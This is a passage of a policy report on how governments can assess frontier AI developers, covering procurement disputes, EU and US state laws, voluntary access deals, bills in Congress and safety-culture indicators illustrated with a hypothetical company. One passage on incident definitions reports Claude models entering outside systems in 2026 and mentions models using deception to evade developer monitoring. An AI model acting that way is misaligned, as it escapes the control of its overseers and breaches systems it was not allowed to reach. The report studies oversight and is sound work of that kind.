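In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but they then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work.

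The department relied on two legal bases, so Anthropic went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

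Neither ruling depended on whether Anthropic can do dangerous work safely. A military buyer has a legitimate interest in knowing that a supplier won't alter a system the military depends on, and that is partly a question about the supplier's organization. Buying power can also serve safety if the buyer wants it to. But the Pentagon was using its buying power to get wider use of the model, and the limits it objected to were meant to prevent uses that Anthropic thought dangerous.

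The dispute makes access clauses harder to negotiate, because a developer's lawyers will now ask whether internal records shown to a safety assessor could be used in a fight over contract terms. An agency could address this concern by agreeing to use the records only for the assessment and to keep them from the officials who negotiate contracts, and it would be wise to offer these limits before anyone asks.

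### Laws that compel disclosure

The European Union has the strongest enacted powers over these companies. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article gives officials a right to enter offices, attend meetings or interview staff. The EU could therefore demand Larkfield's log, if it knew to ask for it, but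 would have trouble getting the tester's account.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on what developers choose to write. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes both laws and a similar one from Illinois as built around transparency, safety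 frameworks and incident reporting.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, describes the law's design as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part so far, because the law provides for no routine inspections or audits. The report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

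The definition of an incident illustrates the difficulty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also cover a model that uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody was hurt when Claude models entered outside systems in 2026, and Anthropic attributed their behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. A developer could plausibly decide that such an event fell outside the definition and not report it, even though it would be among the most useful things for an assessor to know about.

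Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state Senate passed this requirement, but the House version of the bill lacks it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers have been negotiating since July 30, and the bill will fail if they don't agree by January 5, 2027.

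The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain evidence that the state laws do not cover. When it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It can also order companies to file special reports for a study of an industry, as it did with several AI companies and their investors in January 2024. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, which can take months.

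The FTC could get Larkfield's log and question the manager under oath. But it would first need a consumer protection theory, for example that the company advertised a release procedure it did not follow. Testimony with lawyers present is also a poor way to learn how people normally behave. For example, the manager would probably say, truthfully, that nobody told the tester to lower the grade.

### Access by agreement

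Government AI institutes get most of their access through voluntary arrangements with developers. In August 2024 the US institute, a part of the Commerce Department now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. These arrangements mainly cover model testing, so an institute that wanted to read release records or interview engineers would have to ask again. A willing company can grant extensive access, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access similar to an employee's.

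In June 2026 the White House added another voluntary channel for government access to models through *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create any mandatory licensing.

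Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only and has no explicit basis in statute. The think tank, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that outsiders cannot check whether it was. The administration finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

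Secrecy creates practical problems for assessors in other countries. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists, among the points still unclear in October, whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. Early testing in London could depend on the answer. The order provides for access to models but doesn't mention the staff or records of the companies that make them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, deals more directly with the developer's organization. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. Trump called the accord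 morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

In December the White House set dates for these commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now also develops AI, agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Under the terms Mascellino describes, their reports go to the company's own board, so a government that wants to read them will have to secure access separately. That would be easiest now, while the companies are still drafting the auditors' contracts.

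### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of December 4, 2026, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both rely on independent verification organizations to do the testing. Trahan's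 original bill had Republican co-sponsors and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure.

Placing evaluators inside the company is the most interesting idea for judging the organization. Their formal job would be to test models, but people who work in a company learn things that no document request would turn up, such as which meetings matter and whose objections get an answer. Whether evaluators could use what they learn depends on the final text of the legislation. Congress would have to state that they may attend release meetings, read internal records and speak to staff alone, because a company could otherwise limit them to little more than testing the model.

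There is also a case against leaving this work to private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it also warns that a proposed approval requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

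The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors would also have to reintroduce it. If developers kept changing at their 2026 pace, inspectors who arrived in the second half of 2028 would find quite different companies.

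### Trade secrets, security and legal privilege

Developers have good reasons to resist some of this access, most obviously that their training methods are worth a lot of money to competitors. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information. For outside auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report.

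They also suggest letting an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to hand over. This could help with a million lines of logs, but it is risky for judging an organization. At Larkfield, the important detail is one changed word in one entry, which a summary would very likely omit. An assessor who accepts summaries should be able to pick entries at random and read the originals.

Security is a stronger objection to testing models than to examining the company. Anyone who holds model weights or a list of unrepaired flaws becomes a target for thieves. Meeting minutes, calendars and interviews are less dangerous to share and often don't reveal how to build or attack anything. Executive Order 14409 makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, and to limits on use. An organizational assessment could adopt the same protections and limits,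 with clearances for the few people who need technical secrets.

Legal privilege may prevent an assessor from demanding the best account of what went wrong in a serious incident. Companies often have their lawyers run the investigation, and the lawyers' communications with staff are then generally confidential even against a subpoena. Sharing the account voluntarily is risky for the company, because a court may decide that doing so waived the privilege and that the company must give the account to people who are suing it.

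Under federal law, a bank can give privileged material to its supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. No such law covers AI developers, and a bill meant to elicit candid incident reports from them should probably include a similar provision. In the meantime, privilege protects what an employee told the developer's lawyer but not the underlying facts, so an assessor can still ask an engineer what happened during an incident.

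### The routes compared

A government can combine these routes, for instance by using a voluntary agreement to gain access quickly and a statute to keep it if the company withdraws consent.

| Route | What an assessor can see | Speed | Power to compel | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility determination | Whatever the bidder supplies to show it is fit | Before award | None, beyond declining to buy | It loses the contract |
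| Negotiated access clause | Records, staff, meetings and premises named in the contract | As fast as the contract provides | Contractual | The agency can withhold payment or terminate, if the terms allow |
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and the model, including source code | Formal requests with deadlines; evaluations take longer | Strong | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
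| California's SB 53 | Published framework, risk summaries and incident reports | 24 hours or 15 days for incidents | Limited to the required disclosures, unless the state investigates | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| FTC demand | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Months if the company contests it | Strong, within consumer protection law | The FTC asks a court to enforce the demand |
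| Agreement with CAISI or the UK institute | Mainly models; more if the company consents | Potentially days or weeks | None | Access ends |
| White House accord | External audit, with reports to the company's board | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026; no date for results | None in law | Political pressure |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models, through evaluators inside the company; other access depends on the final text | Mostly 18 months after enactment | Strong, if Congress passes it | Civil penalties or a blocked release |

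## Staffing an assessment and keeping it independent

An agency that gets access to a developer's records and employees still needs people who can interpret what they learn. The government bodies that test AI models have hired mainly technical staff, who can do only part of this work.

### Who should be on the team

Each kind of specialist would see Larkfield's downgraded finding differently. An AI engineer could rerun the test in Portuguese and decide whether the failure deserved the grade "serious". This check is necessary because testers sometimes overrate problems, and the lower grade might have been right. But an engineer may well lose interest once Larkfield has repaired the filter.

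An organizational psychologist, who studies how people behave in groups and under authority, would care more about the three earlier findings that lost their grade in launch week. But a psychologist who can't judge the filter might be impressed by a candid, friendly team that does poor technical work.

Inspectors from nuclear power, aviation or banking are used to following one item through a company's paperwork and asking for earlier versions, so they are the most likely to notice a changed word. But their instincts can mislead them at an AI developer, where rewriting procedures every few months may be sensible even though it would be alarming at a reactor.

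A survey statistician would check which staff made up the 87% who felt able to raise concerns. If Larkfield had 2,000 staff and 40 of them worked on launches, all 40 could be afraid to speak and the company-wide figure would change by at most two percentage points. The statistician still couldn't tell from the numbers why they were afraid. The team also needs a lawyer to enforce its access and protect the tester's identity, but the lawyer would find no violations, because nobody at Larkfield broke a rule.

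One person may cover two of these fields, and a small team can borrow a statistician for a few weeks. But the team can't do without the engineer or the psychologist for long, because most of the hard questions are partly technical and partly about people.

### The intelligent customer

An agency can hire a firm to do much of this work, but it then has to know whether the firm did it well. British nuclear regulation calls an organization that can judge a contractor's work an "intelligent customer". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, wrote its guidance on this for inspectors who assess the companies that run those sites. Under ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), such a company must be able to see when it needs outside work, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and review the result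 before accepting it.

The company can contract out the work but remains responsible for safety. ONR says decisions about contractors contributed to the 2005 Buncefield oil depot explosion, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, and events during reactor construction at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland.

An intelligent customer doesn't have to be able to do the detailed analysis itself. It does have to understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and present the safety argument to the regulator in its own words. ONR suggests that inspectors pick some contracted work and ask the company to explain:

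- how it judged that it needed outside expertise
- how it arrived at the specification
- how it assessed the technical quality of the bids, and why it chose this contractor
- how it monitored the work, and how it decided that its monitoring was adequate
- how it concluded that the finished product was good enough

Inspectors also look for essential posts that only one person can fill, and for a plan in case that person leaves. *Intelligent customer capability*, from Britain's general workplace safety regulator (HSE), similarly treats "corporate memory" as a key part of that capability and links it to staff turnover.

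ONR wrote these tests for nuclear companies, but they apply to governments too. NASA would have struggled to pass the last two on Starliner, because it left Boeing's simulator data unread and accepted thrusters that nobody fully understood. Suppose an agency pays a firm to assess Larkfield and receives a long report that finds the company sound. The agency would need competent staff to check much of the report's substance. Such staff could notice that the firm had interviewed nobody during a launch week, and could refuse the report until the firm had done so.

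ONR requires a reactor's owner to always treat the designer as an outside resource, not as part of the owner's core safety capability, even though the designer may understand a new reactor better than the owner for years. This rule fits AI especially well because agencies that evaluate AI models often depend on the developer's engineers to set up access and explain odd results. Those engineers may be very helpful, but the agency can't count their knowledge as its own expertise.

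### How dependence affects judgment

Even an honest assessor can go easy on a developer it depends on. An institute that will want early access to the next model has a reason to put off an awkward request until after the launch. An agency that uses a developer's model for its own work would suffer if it found the developer unfit. Similarly, NASA's wish to keep two suppliers led it to take more risk with Boeing.

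An agency's mission can also bias it toward the companies. In March 2026, the focus areas that NIST, the US standards agency, listed for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation included secure deployment, but also spreading AI through the economy, promoting US AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). These are legitimate aims, but officials who must promote an industry will find it harder to report that one of its leading companies is dysfunctional. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

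The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear company that relies on a single specialist contractor to write down why it does so, what could go wrong, and what it would do if the contract ended. A government that relies on an AI developer could do the same before assessing it. Officials will be under pressure not to reach a bad finding if they can't describe what they would do afterward.

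### Four safeguards

A technical authority is a senior specialist who can approve or refuse technical decisions and does not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. After the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Managers can still ignore such a specialist, and Starliner's technical authorities felt ignored in 2024. In an AI assessment, the official who signs the finding should not report to the office that wants to buy the model. Independence does not ensure that the official is well informed, however, and a technical authority who gets all their data from the program can still be wrong.

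A standing outside panel can watch the agency as well as the company. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the panel observes the agency's operations and decisions directly, visits contractors' sites, and advises on hazards, safety standards, and "management and culture related to safety". The panel can only advise, but since the Columbia disaster it has had to report every year to both the administrator and Congress, so the administrator can't easily suppress a critical report.

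The panel's report on 2025 discussed at length NASA's ability to oversee its contractors. An earlier report by the panel, covered in Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks*, had described NASA's growing use of "service contracts", the kind it signed for Starliner. SpaceQ, a space news site, quotes the panel's finding that this "mentality and culture" sometimes conflicted with NASA's own responsibility for a spacecraft still in development. The panel asked NASA to restructure its contracts across the agency so that its insight and oversight are in proportion to the risks it carries.

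The panel also warned that people had left NASA in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years", and that the workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960. These problems make each other worse, because an agency that can see less of a contractor's work needs more experienced people to know what to ask for.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later measured the losses. Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026) reports that about 4,000 civil servants left in 2025, roughly 22% of the workforce, and that 25 of NASA's 36 largest projects were affected. Some teams had fewer experienced people to review technical decisions. Yet GAO's *NASA* (2026) also found that most major projects in development had reported no delays or cost overruns over the past year. This is only slightly reassuring,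 since a project with fewer reviewers may stay on schedule because nobody stops it. According to NASA, Isaacman responded to the panel with plans that included turning contractors into civil servants.

The third safeguard is a limit on moving between agency and company. A total ban would be foolish because it would exclude people who know from the inside how a developer works and where to look for problems. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute's biographies list other leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But people who come from a developer may still have friends there, or shares worth more than years of government pay, and an official who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now.

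US conflict-of-interest law generally keeps federal officials off matters that affect their own finances. Banking law also generally bars senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they examined until a year after they leave government. An AI agency could copy both rules. It could also keep recent recruits off assessments of their former employers, while still letting them explain to colleagues how those companies work. Resident inspectors can also become loyal to the company they inspect, even if they never take a job there.

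An assessor's pay should not depend on the result. Under the White House accord, developers will hire their own auditors, who may want to be hired again the next year. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

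The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the improvement. A smokestack is also easier to recheck than a judgment about a company's culture. A government could still choose the auditors, collect the fee from developers in advance, and have a second team repeat a few of the interviews.

### Who does this work now

The US center has the weakest position of the three main government bodies. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a think tank that wants the center to grow, puts it at $15 million. In June, NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) set out a plan to raise the budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Even $10 million,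 the lowest of these figures, is only twice what NASA paid SpaceX for one culture review.

Unstable leadership and pressure on its independence may be worse problems for the center than money. Its director lasted only days in April, the replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST now doubles as acting director. ABC News also reports that the center stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, which could happen even if those fears prove right.

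Some work connected with the center still reaches the public. In October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks it had built with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and, if the one-eighth comparison is right, about $80 million a year in funding. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it describes its work as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks, and advancing safeguards.

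The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but few people to use them. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and that the office had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Mythos. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Its budget is part of the Commission's.

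None of the three mentions specialists in assessing organizations in its public account of its staff. Some employees may have the right background, but nobody appears to have that job. ONR does have such specialists: an "Organisational Capability Specialist" helped write its guidance, and inspectors can call on a specialist in leadership and management for safety. The British government could therefore lend its AI institute someone who has done this work at nuclear sites, as an inexpensive experiment. The specialist would need to work alongside an AI engineer.

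### Government staff or private auditors

Government assessors can hold legal powers and security clearances, and they take no fees from the companies they judge. Since only a handful of developers matter most, one permanent team could get to know all of them and tell whether a practice that looks odd at one company is normal at the others. The team would also remember what a company promised last time. CAISI's troubles are the best argument against relying on such a team alone, since a government can cut its funding, replace its leaders or stop it from publishing.

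Private auditors can offer higher pay and hire a psychologist within weeks. A change of administration doesn't remove their directors. If a government accredits several firms, they can try different methods, and it can drop a firm that misses a serious problem. But accreditation requires an agreed standard and officials who can tell good audits from bad ones, so the government still needs to be an intelligent customer.

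The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a middle option for the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. It would use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that don't rely on developers' money because their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. The paper also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for these tests and decides which models meet it.

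These centers could also assess organizations if they hired the right people. But the proposal has the Defense Department choose the centers, and the department spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic. An assessor needs to be independent of a developer's opponents as well as the developer.

A small permanent government team should probably set the questions, hold the legal powers and make the final judgment, while outside firms or research centers do much of the fieldwork. A standing panel should report on the whole arrangement to the legislature. This would cost more than using one kind of assessor, and the panel could not overrule a government that ignored it, but officials would find it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding.

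### Questions for the agency

Before an agency examines a developer, it should be able to answer these questions about itself:

- Who on its staff could read a report that finds the developer sound and explain why it might be wrong? If there is only one such person, who takes over when they leave?
- What will the agency do if the finding is bad? Does it have another supplier, or could it manage without one?
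- Does anyone who will sign the finding report to someone who wants to buy, deploy or promote the model?
- Which team members have worked for this developer or a competitor, own shares in one, or hope to work there?
- Who chose the outside assessors, who pays them, and can the developer drop them after a bad report?
- Which of the agency's conclusions rest on explanations from the developer's own engineers, and who has checked them?
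- Who can delay, edit or suppress the finding, and would anyone outside the agency find out?
- When did the agency last reject something a developer gave it?

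## Setting the standard a safe organization must meet

Two competent assessors could attend the same friendly launch meeting at Larkfield, and one might note how open it was while the other noted that nobody challenged anything. "Good safety culture" is too vague a standard to resolve their disagreement. A team needs to break the idea into signs it can mark as present or absent, and should do so before seeing the evidence, because afterward it is tempting to adjust the standard to suit the company. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem since the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

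### Nine traits from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees reactors and most other civilian uses of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviors that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to "emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits:

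1. Leadership safety values and actions: leaders show a commitment to safety in what they decide and do.
2. Problem identification and resolution: people find safety issues promptly, evaluate them fully, and fix them as their significance requires.
3. Personal accountability: everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
4. Work processes: people plan and control their work so as to maintain safety.
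5. Continuous learning: people look for ways to learn about safety and act on them.
6. Environment for raising concerns: staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.
7. Effective safety communication: communications keep a focus on safety.
8. Respectful work environment: trust and respect run through the organization.
9. Questioning attitude: people avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions in order to catch errors.

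Reactor owners, medical and industrial users of radioactive material, and members of the public agreed on the first eight traits at a workshop in 2010. The NRC's staff added the ninth because they thought the list needed something about complacency. An industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, compared the traits with its own safety culture survey and found that they matched reasonably well. This suggests that the traits correspond to real differences in how nuclear workers see their workplaces, but it doesn't show that plants with these traits have fewer accidents.

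The NRC's staff started with a definition of safety culture from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That definition gives safety "overriding priority", and the staff adapted it to cover security and uses other than power plants. The IAEA's *Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020) has ten traits, most of them close to the American ones, but it lists decision-making as a separate trait. That suits AI developers, since much of the danger depends on a few decisions about what to train and release. The IAEA's safety requirements also require senior managers to commission regular assessments of safety culture, including independent ones, but they bind a company only if its own government adopts them.

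### Why the traits are not a rule

The NRC set out the traits as expectations in a policy statement, which it cannot enforce, rather than in a regulation. It regulates hospitals and industrial X-ray crews as well as reactors, and it recognized that building a safety culture would be more complex in some settings than in others. It also thought a policy statement was "a more effective way to engage stakeholders". In the statement, the NRC says it can monitor performance for signs of a weak culture but "will not monitor or trend values", a task it leaves to the companies.

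There is a good reason for this restraint: a company can't tell in advance whether it complies with a rule to have a questioning attitude, and an inspector who enforced one would be judging what people believe. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2014) mocked the agency for announcing how "swell" a positive safety culture would be without requiring one. His complaint has some merit, because the companies that most need to change are the least likely to respond to an expectation that isn't a requirement.

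But the NRC does have binding rules about some of the behavior that a good culture should produce. For example, reactor owners must correct significant problems and may not retaliate against workers who report them. A government could do the same for AI by publishing the traits as an expectation and making a few observable behaviors compulsory.

The nuclear model is changing. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) describes a "wholesale revision" of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents at the NRC, and questions whether the agency has evaluated the combined effect on safety. Anyone who adopts the traits should check whether the oversight that supported them still exists.

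### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest equivalent for AI. Independent experts drafted the code, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks companies to divide responsibility for severe risks among four parties. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and "must not also be responsible for" the business that produces them. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

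Under the code, the board and executives should also make sure these people get suitable resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. This provision is more concrete than anything in the nine nuclear traits, and an assessor can check it.

On culture, the code asks companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what one looks like:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff
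- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence
- "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns"
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year
- it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks

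The examples are joined by "and/or", so a company need not show all of them, and they vary a lot in value. Evidence that a junior engineer's objection changed a release would be much more useful than the annual reminder, which shows only that the company sent an email.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the AI Act, which the EU can now enforce, but has to show compliance in another way.

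A company could sign the code before its published policy matched it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers with the code in November 2025, and some may have changed their policies since. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model, and the decision then went to the board and a separate trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group made recommendations that the company's leaders could reject, and a board committee could reverse the leaders' decisions. Meta's policy gave the decision to a "leadership team" without specifying who was on it. xAI's policy did not clearly define how the company decided on releases and named no oversight body. The comparison found no published safety framework for the three Chinese developers it covered.

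### Eight indicators for an AI developer

The table applies eight of the NRC's nine traits to an AI developer. It leaves out "respectful work environment" because an assessor will learn more about that trait from a survey or interview than from any single sign. Most of the signs are events or habits, which are harder to fake than documents.

| Trait | Observable sign | Evidence | What would count against it | How a company could fake it |
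|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Someone with no stake in the launch can halt a training run or release, and has done so | System permissions; records of past halts | This person hears about launches only after the company announces the date | Halt a minor release that was late anyway |
| Questioning attitude | Evaluation results change decisions | Release plans from before and after each evaluation | Managers rewrite the thresholds once they see the results | Propose an absurdly risky plan, then "change" it |
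| Work processes | Safety staff get the computing time they were promised | Usage logs compared with the written promise | Product work displaces safety tests before a launch | Label product work as safety work |
| Problem identification and resolution | Severity grades fall only for stated technical reasons | The edit history of the log | Downgrades cluster in launch weeks | Agree on the grade by phone before anyone logs it |
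| Environment for raising concerns | People who objected to a launch still get good work | Past objections compared with later promotions, transfers and departures | Objectors lose responsibilities or leave | Promote one well-known dissenter |
| Effective safety communication | Bad news reaches the decision-maker intact | The tester's report beside the slides for the release meeting | The slides leave out the caveats | Attach the full report an hour before the meeting |
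| Continuous learning | A lesson from one incident changes practice in other teams and at contractors | Spot checks for the same fault elsewhere | The same cause turns up again | Publish a new policy and close the case |
| Personal accountability | Every team of AI agents has a human owner who can explain what it did | Access records; a conversation about a recent alert | The owner approves everything within seconds | Put one person's name on hundreds of agents |

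Some of these signs are ambiguous. If nobody has ever halted a release at Larkfield, the company may plan well enough that nobody needed to, or its staff may be too afraid to try. An assessor could look for a release that came close to the company's own limits and ask what happened. Evaluations at a careful company might rarely change a decision because its managers had already allowed time for bad results.

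### Computing time, worked through

Safety staff need computing power to test models and study their behavior, and product teams want the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control future AI systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The public promise didn't specify how much the team should get in any one year, so outsiders would have struggled to tell when the company had broken it.

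The assessor therefore starts by establishing exactly what the company promised. Suppose Larkfield has promised its safety staff 10,000 GPU-hours a week (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The assessor asks who set that number and how much the safety staff had requested, because a company can easily keep a promise that is too small.

The next piece of evidence is the log of the software that assigns work to the chips. It shows that in the three weeks before the launch, safety staff got only 2,000 GPU-hours a week, a fifth of what Larkfield had promised them. Larkfield made up most of the shortfall in the other ten weeks of the quarter, when the extra time was much less useful. The quarterly total of 124,000 GPU-hours, or 95% of the 130,000 promised, is therefore accurate but falsely reassuring.

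There may be an innocent explanation: the safety staff might have had no tests ready, or a hardware failure might have affected everyone. The assessor can check whether safety jobs were waiting and how much compute product teams got in the same weeks. If product teams got more than usual while safety tests waited, somebody probably chose to prioritize the launch.

The assessor then draws 30 of the jobs labeled "safety" at random and asks an engineer on the assessment team to read them. If nine of them mainly made the model better at writing code, the true figure is well below 95%. Some work serves both purposes, so the team should agree on how to count it before the engineer starts reading.

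The last step is to find out which tests didn't run and whether the release committee knew. The shortage did little harm if the committee postponed the launch until the tests were done. But if it released the model without knowing that a test hadn't run, the indicator is absent regardless of the quarterly total.

A standard written in advance might read: "Present if safety staff received at least 90% of the promised time in every launch month, and no required test was dropped for lack of time." If Larkfield can't produce the log, the assessor should record the indicator as "not established" and find out why. Brundage and colleagues note that a company that can't account for its computing may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

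### When AI agents do the work

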